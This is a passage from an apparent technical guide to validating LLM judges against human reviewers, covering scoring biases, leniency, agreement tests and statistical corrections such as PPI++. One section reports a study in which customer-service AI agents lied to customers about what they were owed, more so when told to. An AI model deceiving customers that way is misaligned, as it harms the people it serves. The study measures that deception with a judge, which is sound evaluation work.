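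The evidence on length also conflicts. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the strongest preference for longer answers in Soumik's test. Soumik's pairs isolate the effect of padding, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers that differed in many ways. Such biases are also hard to measure. Soumik had to correct an earlier analysis that confused the longer answer with the one in first position, and a few sentences in his paper still describe the old result. Each of his five judges correctly chose a complete answer over one cut off partway in 88% to 100% of cases. None of the remedies he tried reduced the preference for padding in every model.

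Formatting had the largest effect. It might make an answer easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, while every automated judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Written reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's bias from 0.76 to 0.60 and Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.68 to 0.49. Removing the formatting before the judge sees the answers is simpler and should work better, unless the criterion is about layout.

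A judge that passes or fails each answer separately can't be biased by the order of the answers, but padding and bullet points may still affect its verdicts. The shop can check this by having the judge score plain and formatted versions of 50 of the shop's answers.

### Preference for its own model family

A judge may favour answers from models made by the same company. This is harder to measure than the effect of formatting, because those answers may be better. On 50 pairs of Gemini and Claude answers, Soumik found that judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. He later added 100 pairs covering the families of all five judges, but the paper's main text does not report the size of the effect.

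A team can measure a judge's bias toward its own model family by comparing its scores with those of human reviewers on answers from that family and another. Suppose reviewers pass 80% of the answers from each model. If the judge passes 88% of the answers from its own family and 82% of the others, it is somewhat lenient overall and favors its own family by a further six points. This bias matters most when the team is choosing between models from different companies. The easiest precaution is to use a judge from a third company, or one from each company being compared, and have people check the close calls.

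### Leniency and false alarms

The shop's scorer misses two thirds of the bad answers, and many LLM judges do worse. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* reports a Singapore study in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged the feedback from all 14. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the wrong feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most wrong feedback (53.5%), but it accepted only 83.8% of the correct feedback, the lowest share of any model.

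Taking a majority vote of all 14 judges only slightly reduced the largest error in estimating how much of a model's feedback was correct, from 17.6 to 14.8 percentage points. If most judges miss a mistake, the majority vote passes it. AICET also tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object. This cut the largest error to 2.8 points.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each judge catches 25% of the bad feedback, wrongly rejects 4% of the good, and makes its mistakes independently. At least eight of the 14 would object to only about 1% of the bad feedback, while at least four would object to 48% of it and to just 0.2% of the good. Real judges share many mistakes, so the actual benefit depends on the models. The veto also coped better with missing data, which matters because nearly 10% of the judges' verdicts were missing or malformed. (A later section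 explains how to correct a lenient judge's pass rate using human labels.)

Other judges are too strict. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes 21 judges that monitor AI tools for schoolteachers. Serious failures were so rare that only 0.6% of the judges' alarms were correct. Even a low rate of false alarms can cause this. If five of 10,000 replies are bad, a judge that flags all five and 1% of the others will raise about 105 alarms, fewer than 5% of them correct.

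Russell's team made the rubrics less strict, chose a suitable model for each judge, and raised an alarm only if the reply failed in every one of several runs. The share of alarms that were correct rose to 49%. The judges still caught every example in a set of invented, extreme failures, but that doesn't show how many subtler failures they now miss.

Requiring unanimity is almost the opposite of a minority veto, so each team's rule would make the other team's problem worse. The right choice depends on whether the judge passes or flags too much, which a team can learn only from its own human-labelled set. Apollo Research found that Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge failures more severely than Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models, so a rule or threshold chosen for one model may not suit another.

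### Consistent verdicts on the wrong thing

A judge can be scored on how often it keeps its verdict after a harmless edit and on how often it changes its verdict after an edit that matters. Chen and colleagues argue that neither score means much without the other, because a judge that passes everything would get full marks on the first and zero on the second, while a judge that reversed its verdict after any edit would get the opposite scores.

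They tested seven language models as judges of whether a claim goes further than its evidence. To avoid using one model's opinion to test another, they had three people decide which edits changed the meaning, and kept only the edits on which a majority agreed. The judges averaged 0.319 for noticing such edits, but Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed 56% of them and Llama 4 Scout noticed 9%. Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, and larger ones may do better.

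The judges caught 38% of edits that made a claim cover more cases, but only 26% of edits that made it more certain. They caught 45% of edits like changing "some" to "all", but only 21% of those that removed a cautious word such as "may". In a support chat, "your kettle may qualify for a replacement" and "your kettle qualifies for a replacement" differ only slightly, but the second is a promise. The shop should therefore include a few unjustified promises among the harmful edits it uses to test its judge.

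Good results on a public benchmark don't rule out this kind of failure. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers a benchmark labels as better, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs were right on 55% to 67% of pairs, including 67% of the human votes in MT-Bench. On another benchmark, RewardBench, always choosing the shorter answer is right about 60% of the time. Part of a judge's score could come from responding to style.

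The ranking of judges also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges by chance-corrected agreement on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose answers are objectively right or wrong. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on both kinds of benchmark. Their rankings may not hold for every set-up, because they switched off the built-in reasoning of seven of the newer models to make the comparison fair.

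### Google's audit method

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. The first part is to run the judge several times on the same outputs, because large swings in its scores suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. The second is to compare the judge with human experts, using a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The third is to use a separate judge for each criterion, so that polished writing can't raise the score for accuracy, and to have at least two different models score the same output.

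This is a sensible minimum, and the comparison with experts is the most important part. An earlier Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, suggests 30 to 50 human-rated examples for this comparison. That is enough to find an obviously broken judge but not to measure leniency well. If 15% of 40 answers are bad, the test includes only six bad ones, and a judge that catches all six could still miss more than a third of bad answers overall.

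Google also suggests that agreement between models can help a team notice, without immediate human review, when its scoring gets worse. But models can make the same mistakes, so *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated.

### What automation does to objectivity

Replacing ten reviewers with one LLM judge removes the differences between reviewers, but also the benefit of averaging over them. If reviewers' personal pass rates vary with a standard deviation of five points, as in the earlier example, splitting the answers evenly among ten reviewers cuts the effect on the overall pass rate to 1.6 points. If an LLM judge is five points too lenient, the overall pass rate will be five points too high, and every team that uses the same model and prompt will have much the same error.

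An automated scorer's repeatable errors are easier to measure and allow for than the errors of a human panel, which change whenever somebody leaves or gets tired. Automated scores are therefore more objective in the sense that they depend less on who is scoring, but this doesn't make them more accurate.

Like thumbs ratings, a judge's score becomes less trustworthy once developers start working to improve it. If the judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points and a developer tries twenty sets of instructions, the highest-scoring set is likely to be one that produces a lot of bullet points.

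The judge's error can also change over time. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update a model without telling anyone. The shop should use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one, and rerun the judge every week on the same 50 stored answers. If the verdicts change while the answers and prompt stay the same, the shop needs to measure the judge's errors again before it trusts the next pass rate.

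## Testing whether a scorer can replace reviewers

Before a team replaces reviewers with an automated scorer, it needs evidence that the scorer's judgments are about as good as theirs. This evidence comes from a set of outputs labelled by humans, and a badly sampled set can make a poor scorer look excellent.

### Drawing the human-labelled set

The number of bad answers in the set matters more than the size of the set. Suppose the shop wants a scorer that catches at least 80% of bad answers. If the set contains 60 bad answers and the scorer catches 54, the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 95%, which is just good enough. If the set contains only 30 and the scorer also catches 90%, the interval starts at 74%. Reviewers fail about 15% of the shop's answers, so it would take a random sample of 400 to find 60 bad ones. Scoring them costs $1,600 at $4 a score, or $4,800 if three people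 score each answer.

Oversampling the answers that the scorer fails lets reviewers find bad answers with fewer reviews, but the shop then has to weight the results. The shop's scorer passes 90% of answers. About 11% of the answers it passes are bad, and so are half of those it fails. If reviewers score 150 of each, they will find about 17 bad answers among the passes and 75 among the fails. On a simple count, the scorer caught 75 of the 92 bad answers, or 82%. But passes are nine times as common as fails in normal use, and weighting the counts to match lowers the figure to 33%.

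The shop can't apply this weighting to answers that customers complained about, because it doesn't know how often each kind of fault leads to a complaint. It should use those answers to improve the scorer and leave them out of the final test.

The shop should tune the scorer's prompt on one part of the set and keep the rest unseen until the prompt is final. Otherwise, the best prompt's score will be partly due to luck. If the shop tried twenty prompts that were each right 85% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, the best would score about 92% on 100 answers. Real prompts make similar mistakes, so the best score would be inflated by less. If the scorer fails the final test and the shop rewrites the prompt, it will need fresh answers for the next test.

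### How well a reviewer would have done

Reviewers disagree with one another, so no scorer can agree with all of them, and 100% agreement is the wrong target. The rate at which two reviewers agree is too low a target if the team compares the scorer with a majority verdict. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers will agree on 82% of answers. An equally accurate scorer will agree with the majority of three reviewers on 88%, six points more, because the majority makes fewer mistakes than any one reviewer.

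*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in published studies of LLM judges for software work. In one study, six people rated commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. On how well a message explained the reason for the change, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 with the reviewers' median score, while the reviewers had an alpha of 0.69 with one another. When the paper compared each reviewer with the median of the other five, the reviewers' alpha rose to 0.78, slightly above GPT-4's.

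They made the same correction for code summaries and for ratings of code readability. The best judge from each original study scored below the human level on every criterion, although the difference on readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges.

Disputed outputs can also mislead, since selecting outputs because certain people disagreed about them guarantees that those people will have low agreement. GPT-4-turbo beat the human level by 0.43 on the Java summaries that reviewers disagreed about most. To test whether the selection could produce such a lead, He and colleagues gave one reviewer the judge's role and used the other two reviewers' disagreement to decide which summaries counted as disputed. That reviewer beat the other two by 0.48.

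A team using this comparison should have at least four people score each output. With three, excluding one leaves only two, and their median is hardly more reliable than a single score.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the idea of leaving one reviewer out into a yes-or-no test. For pass-or-fail verdicts, it works as follows.

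1. At least three reviewers and the scorer judge the same random sample of outputs, usually 50 to 100.
2. The team leaves out one reviewer, say Ana. For each output, it calculates what share of the other reviewers agree with Ana and what share agree with the scorer.
3. It counts how often the scorer does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the scorer. A tie counts for both.
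4. It tests whether the scorer's share is higher than Ana's share minus a margin, which allows for the scorer's lower cost.
5. It repeats this for every reviewer. The scorer passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For numeric scores, the team measures the distance from the other reviewers' scores instead of counting matches. The statistic in step 4 is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n).

Here d is Ana's share minus the scorer's, ε is the margin and n is the number of outputs. Each output counts as 1 if Ana does better, −1 if the scorer does and 0 for a tie, and s is the standard deviation of these values. A large negative t favours the scorer. Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 when the scorer would replace experts, 0.15 for trained non-experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.

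Suppose Ana does better on 9 of the shop's 100 answers, the scorer does better on 6, and they tie on 85. Ana's share is 94% and the scorer's is 91%, so d is 0.03 and s is about 0.39. With a margin of 0.2, t is −4.4 and the scorer wins. With a margin of 0.1, t is −1.8 and the p-value is about 0.04, which would normally count as significant. But the procedure corrects for testing several reviewers, which gives the scorer several chances to win by luck. If the results for the other two reviewers were similar, the scorer would lose against all three. With 200 answers and the same proportions, it would win.

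The margin can therefore decide the outcome. The team should set it before seeing the results, by judging how much accuracy it would give up to save money. Calderon and colleagues also suggest requiring the scorer to win against more than half of the reviewers when the stakes are high.

They tried the test on ten collections of human judgments, with six models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. At least one model passed on eight of the ten with a plain prompt, and on a ninth, which covered summaries, when the prompt included four examples. None passed on MT-Bench, the collection most like a support assistant's work, in which experts compare chatbots' answers.

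Passing also depended on the criterion. On images of skin lesions, every model passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support for young people, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine criteria. The shop should therefore test its scorer separately on policy, clarity and tone.

With a margin of 0.2, the best model usually passed with fewer than 100 outputs, and fewer than 50 were enough in half of the collections. With a margin of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150, and it failed on three collections no matter how many outputs the researchers used.

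A scorer needs a new test after any change to its prompt. Adding four examples to the prompt usually helped, but results on the emotional support task were mixed. With the examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from beating an average of 2% of reviewers to beating 61%, while GPT-4o dropped from 55% to 3%.

When bad outputs are rare, the basic test can pass a scorer that catches none of them. Suppose 15% of answers are bad, each of three reviewers is wrong about 5% of answers, and the scorer approves everything. On average, the left-out reviewer will do better than the scorer on 13% of answers and worse on 4%. That nine-point gap is well within the 20-point margin for experts, so with 100 answers the scorer would usually pass the test. If half of the answers were bad, the gap would be about 40 points and the scorer would fail. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced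 labels. A team should use it, or at least check separately how many bad outputs the scorer catches.

### Correlation, then agreement

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores that 54 models and three trained experts gave to 1,994 answers. The models and experts saw a correct reference answer and scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1.

The researchers first dropped every model whose scores had a correlation below 0.80 with the experts' average, which left 36. Correlation measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Han and colleagues give the example of a judge that always scores 0.3 points too low, which could have a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45.

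They then calculated each remaining judge's average kappa with the three experts and compared it with the experts' kappa with one another, which was about 0.80. A judge passed if its kappa was no more than one standard deviation below the human average. Of the 27 that passed, 23 were within one standard deviation of that average and four were above that range. Han and colleagues call these four "super-consistent", but the highest kappa was 0.813, only slightly above the experts' own.

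The standard deviation comes from only three pairs of experts, so it is a rough benchmark. The number of judges that pass also depends on the cut-off. It would be 18 at half a standard deviation and 33 at 1.96 standard deviations.

Newer models weren't always better. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation, 0.880, while GPT-5's chat version had 0.809. These results apply only where there is a correct reference answer to compare against. The shop can give its judge the refund policy, but it rarely has a reference answer for each customer's message.

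### Choosing an admission threshold

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) set a stricter and simpler rule. The study used an LLM judge to detect whether customer-service agents lied to customers about what they were owed. Two people labelled 60 items without seeing any judge's verdicts, then settled their differences. The researchers developed the judge's prompt on 30 of the items. They drew the other 30 from different test conditions and had people label them only after the prompt was final.

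To qualify, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 and a false-positive rate of at most 15% on both sets. Two of the five candidates qualified. "False-positive rate" here means the share of the judge's accusations that people rejected. More often, the term means the share of honest conversations that the judge calls lies, which can be a very different number.

| Judge | Kappa, development set | Kappa, unseen set | Accusations people rejected | Qualified |
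|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 9.3% | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 2.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.6% | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.58 | 0.86 | 11.0% | No |

All five judges did better on the unseen set, so it was probably easier. Thirty items are also too few to estimate kappa precisely. If half of them were lies and a judge was right about 27, its kappa would be 0.80, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 1. Some of the judges may therefore have passed or failed the threshold by chance.

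The researchers later had the other four judges re-score stored conversations that GPT-5.1 had scored. Gemini's estimates of how often agents lied differed from GPT-5.1's by an average of 3.4 percentage points, less than the 6.8 points for Haiku, which had qualified. Part of Haiku's difference came from unreadable verdicts, which the software counted as "no lie". Agents lied more when told to, according to every judge's scores. But GPT-5.4 mini's estimates of how often customers noticed the lies differed from GPT-5.1's by an average of 27 points. A judge may therefore be good enough for one comparison but useless for another measurement in the same study.

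A kappa of 0.70 is a reasonable requirement for detecting lies about a written policy, but no single value suits every task, because people agree much more on some tasks than on others. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. On the various measures those studies used, agreement between LLM judges and people was 0.82 to 0.93 for structured clinical documentation but only 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. This table compares several tasks. HealthBench and MedHELM are medical benchmarks in the review, and F1 is a score that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

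| Task | Measure | Among people | Scorer with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking answers against a reference (Han and colleagues) | Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | up to 0.81 |
| Content of Java code summaries (He and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Readability of code (He and colleagues) | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | F1 | 0.57–0.73 | 0.57–0.71 |
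| Clinical tasks (MedHELM) | Intraclass correlation | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Finished professional work (*GDPval*) | Percent agreement | 71% | 66% |

A threshold of 0.70 would have ruled out the readability study's own human reviewers, yet on the task of checking against a reference it would allow judges that are clearly worse than a typical expert. In MedHELM, a group of LLM judges agreed with clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.47 versus 0.43). Because the clinicians agreed so little with one another, the judges' agreement with them is weak evidence that anyone's scores are right.

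A sensible rule for the shop would set three requirements for each criterion. The scorer should agree with the other reviewers almost as well as a left-out reviewer does. The lower end of the 95% interval for the share of bad answers it catches should be at least 80%, and it should reject no more than, say, one good answer in twenty. The existing scorer fails because it catches only a third of the bad answers, although it rejects only about 6% of the good ones. If the scorer fails on one criterion, reviewers can keep scoring that criterion while the scorer handles the others. The lie-detection study did something similar when it dropped its label for pressure tactics, on which the judge and people had disagreed roughly a third of the time.

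### High agreement and missed errors

Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found a real case in which agreement was high but detection was poor. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, where only one sentence is supposed to be acceptable. Researchers use these pairs to test language models, and ask native speakers to check that the intended sentence sounds better.

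Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna checked 348 pairs of English sentences, each already judged by about 20 people. In choosing the better sentence of each pair, the models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But in 19 pairs, at most half of the people had preferred the intended sentence. The models caught only 9% to 20% of these pairs, while a single person caught 47% on average.

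When the models rated each sentence separately, they caught more bad pairs but raised many more false alarms. Measured by F1, no model or group of models was equivalent to more than one human reviewer, either in English or on 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. The English set had only 19 bad pairs, so the estimates are imprecise, and the planned comparison between the best model and a panel of three people was inconclusive. The French set had 112, and the best result there matched one person but not three.

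The models' errors also distorted the benchmark. Among pairs that people considered valid, ten other language models were 18.9 points less accurate on those that Gemini's ratings flagged. Removing every flagged pair raised those models' scores by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. Tang and Qu found the same pattern in Dutch, though the ranking of the models barely changed in the original test. If the shop lets a language model decide which of its test questions are valid, it may delete the questions that its assistant gets wrong.

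### Fields with too little human checking

Careful testing of LLM judges is especially important in medicine, but many medical studies do little of it. Of the 49 studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 13 used no human experts to check the judge, and the other 36 used a median of three. Only 13 studies tested for any kind of bias, and 27 used only GPT models as judges.

A few experts can be enough to test a judge on a narrow task, since even the alternative annotator test needs only three. Li, Akhtar and colleagues are more worried about errors that the judge shares with the system under test. If a GPT model wrongly states that two drugs are safe together, a GPT judge may make the same mistake. Their agreement would not show that the answer is correct, and a small group of doctors could miss the error if none specialises in those drugs. For medical uses, the human-labelled set should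 therefore include rare but dangerous errors that specialists have chosen.

Qualified reviewers are hard to find for languages with little training data, which makes LLM judges especially tempting but also hard to test. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) searched a large archive of language research and found 650 papers that mentioned LLM judges, but only 33 that used them in multilingual work or for languages with little training data. Results varied with the language of the prompt. Researchers tended to trust the judges too much, and most relied on a single model.

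A scorer can be accurate overall and still do badly on one group of answers. Suppose 90% of the shop's customers write in English and 10% in Welsh. A scorer that judges 95% of the English answers correctly and 60% of the Welsh ones will be right 91.5% of the time overall. The shop would need enough Welsh answers, and enough Welsh-speaking reviewers, to test the scorer on Welsh separately.

### Research proposals and finished work

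Some tasks are hard for LLM judges even in English and with plenty of expert attention. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, then discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

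The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with them an estimated 77% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. With 92 comparisons, the 95% interval for Fable 5 runs from about 50% to 69%, so even the best result is weak evidence of skill. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of agents.

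The 77% is also an estimate. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly picked a score from one of the two researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion, and checked which proposal had the higher score. This let them include pairs in which no single researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it. A reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that the test was unfair to both sides, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning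 and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both figures, and it isn't obvious which would improve more.

The automated grader in *GDPval* came much closer to human agreement, falling five percentage points short of the experts instead of 17. This may be because the experts were judging finished work, such as spreadsheets and reports, where most faults can be found in the work itself, whereas the value of a research proposal depends on the results of experiments nobody has run yet.

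## Combining many automated scores with few human labels

A scorer that passes a validation test still makes mistakes, and they affect the pass rate it produces. Suppose the shop finds a scorer that just meets its limits, catching 80% of bad answers and rejecting 5% of good ones. If 85% of the assistant's answers are good, the scorer will pass about 84% of them all, which is close enough for most purposes. But it will pass 91% when the true rate is 95%, and 65% when the true rate is 60%. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out only when 80% of answers are good.

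The error can be far larger if a team picked its judge for how well it ranks answers. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 set-ups of LLM judges with 4,501 ratings by US workers of AI-written work from occupations they knew. In 25 of the set-ups, the judge agreed with workers at least 60% of the time about which of two answers was better. But the workers found 61.1% of answers acceptable, while the judges' estimates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. One judge scored answers only 0.12 points too high on average on a nine-point scale, but overstated the acceptable share by 17 percentage points because its scores clustered near the cut-off.

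A team can correct the pass rate if people also score some of the outputs. The two main ways to do this differ in which human labels they need and how much those labels help.

### Undoing the scorer's known errors

Rogan and Gladen published the older method in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. It starts from the formula for the reported pass rate in the first section. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

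reported rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the shop's 100-answer table, the scorer's reported rate was 90%, its sensitivity was 0.94 and its specificity was 0.33. The corrected rate is (0.90 + 0.33 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.33 − 1) = 0.23 / 0.27, or 85%. This must match the reviewers' figure because the shop measured the scorer's errors on the same answers. The formula is useful for answers that nobody has reviewed.

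Suppose the scorer then passes 93% of a new batch. The corrected rate is about 96%. A 3-point rise in the raw rate produces an 11-point rise in the corrected rate, because dividing by 0.27 multiplies every change, including random error, by more than three. A raw rate of 95% would give an impossible corrected rate of 103%, so software caps such results at 100%.

The estimate is just as sensitive to the measured error rates. If the scorer had flagged four of the 15 bad answers instead of five, the formula would correct 90% to 80%. If it had flagged six, the corrected rate would be 88%. With only 100 labels, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 20 points, however many answers the scorer scores. The reviewers' 100 verdicts alone have a margin of about 7 points, so the shop would do better to ignore the scorer.

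The correction works better with a more accurate scorer. Lee and colleagues give an example with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a raw pass rate of 30%. They estimate that with unlimited automated scores, about 200 human labels, half on good outputs and half on bad, give a 95% interval narrower than 10 percentage points. This seems optimistic, since their formula gives about 13 points. The example is also easy, because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't go below that. At a raw rate of 70%, the corrected rate is 67% and the same 200 labels give an interval about 17 points wide. Averaging 200 randomly sampled human verdicts would give an interval about 13 points wide.

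Their analysis also shows when the correction works better than using the same labels for a plain human review. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when half of the outputs are good, and at least 91% when 85% are good. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

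### Correcting with a fresh human sample

The newer method, prediction-powered inference, was introduced in 2023 and combines a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026). It doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose reviewers score 100 randomly chosen answers from a new batch and pass 84% of them. The scorer passes 90% of the same 100 answers and 92% of 2,000 others. On the answers that both have judged, the scorer is 6 points too generous, so the basic estimate subtracts 6 points from its rate on the others:

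0.92 − (0.90 − 0.84) = 0.86.

The same sum can start from the human figure. The scorer passed 2 points more of the unreviewed answers, which suggests that the reviewed sample was slightly worse than the rest, so the estimate goes up from 84% to 86%. With a poor scorer, though, the 2 points could easily be noise. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives them a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (scorer's rate on the others − scorer's rate on the reviewed sample).

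With λ at 1 this is the basic method, and with λ at 0 it is a plain human review. The best value is

λ = covariance of human and automated verdicts / (variance of automated verdicts × (1 + n/N)),

where n is the number of reviewed outputs and N the number of others. The covariance measures how far the two sets of verdicts rise and fall together. For a scorer with the error rates in the 100-answer table, λ is about 0.37, and the estimate is 0.84 + 0.37 × 0.02, or just under 85%.

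This table shows the margins of error that those error rates imply for 100 human labels and 2,000 automated scores.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human verdicts alone | 7.0 points |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 21 points |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 7.6 points |
| PPI++ | 6.6 points |

Only PPI++ improves on the human verdicts, and not by much. The basic method does slightly worse than having no scorer at all.

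In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples the basic method is more precise than Rogan and Gladen's when the labelled outputs are a random part of the batch, unless the scorer is perfect. They also tested the methods on three pairs of chatbots from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair. They kept a random 10% of the votes as labels, used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35 to 0.44 with the basic method, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan and Gladen's correction, the widest of which rules out almost nothing.

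The 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given a standard confidence interval about 0.25 wide, so even PPI++ gained nothing from these judges. The judges were weak: their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, on a scale where guessing scores 1 and a perfect judge scores 2. Relying on them without correction would have been worse, because for some combinations of judge and chatbots, the uncorrected interval never contained the true result.

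If the scorer gives marks from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail, a single weight may not be enough. In simulations, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by using the labelled outputs to estimate the average human score for each automated mark.

### When old labels are still usable

Prediction-powered inference needs new human labels for each batch. Rogan and Gladen's correction can reuse old labels even if the pass rate changes, as long as the scorer still makes each kind of mistake at the same rate.

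The bad update in the first section shows the difference. It lowered the true pass rate from 85% to 75%, but the scorer's rate fell only from 90% to about 87%. Using the error rates from the old 100 answers, Rogan and Gladen's formula gives the correct rate of 75%. Basic prediction-powered inference with the old labels subtracts the old 5-point excess from 87% and gives 82%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the labelled set had a different pass rate from the outputs under test. Of the corrections they compared, only Rogan and Gladen's stayed accurate on average.

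PPI++ is the better method if reviewers can score a random sample of the current batch. Rogan and Gladen's correction suits a team that has a very accurate scorer and a large labelled set, and needs a quick estimate for a batch nobody has reviewed. The labelled set can have a larger share of bad outputs than the batch, as long as its good and bad outputs are each typical of their kind.

Neither method works if the team picks which outputs to label by looking for interesting results and then treats them as a random sample. (The next section discusses choosing outputs because the scorer is unsure of them.)

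### One correction for two models

Teams are most tempted to reuse one model's human labels for another when they compare several models, since labelling one model's outputs costs half as much as labelling two. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler tested this on biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B.

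| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw automated scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, one shared correction | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores already had the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the error much worse. The algebra explains why. If both models get the same sensitivity and specificity, then

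corrected difference = raw difference / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge does better than guessing, the divisor is positive and at most 1. Applying the same correction to both systems can therefore enlarge the raw difference between their scores but can't reverse it, even when the raw scores rank the systems in the wrong order.

The judge was much worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated Gemma's lead by about 10 points, and its interval did not contain the true value.

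Checking beforehand whether the judge's quality differs between models helps but isn't enough. On mathematics questions, Gemma and Qwen were almost equally accurate, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points. The judge's quality was 0.40 on one model's answers and 0.52 on the other's, a gap that could be due to chance. The shared correction still put Qwen ahead by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ put Qwen ahead by 0.9 points, with an interval that included zero.

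The shop should therefore have people label answers from both versions of its assistant. Fiedler also recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals. If either model's figures are poor, the team should make a weaker claim rather than search for a correction that gives the result it prefers.

### How many human reviews to keep

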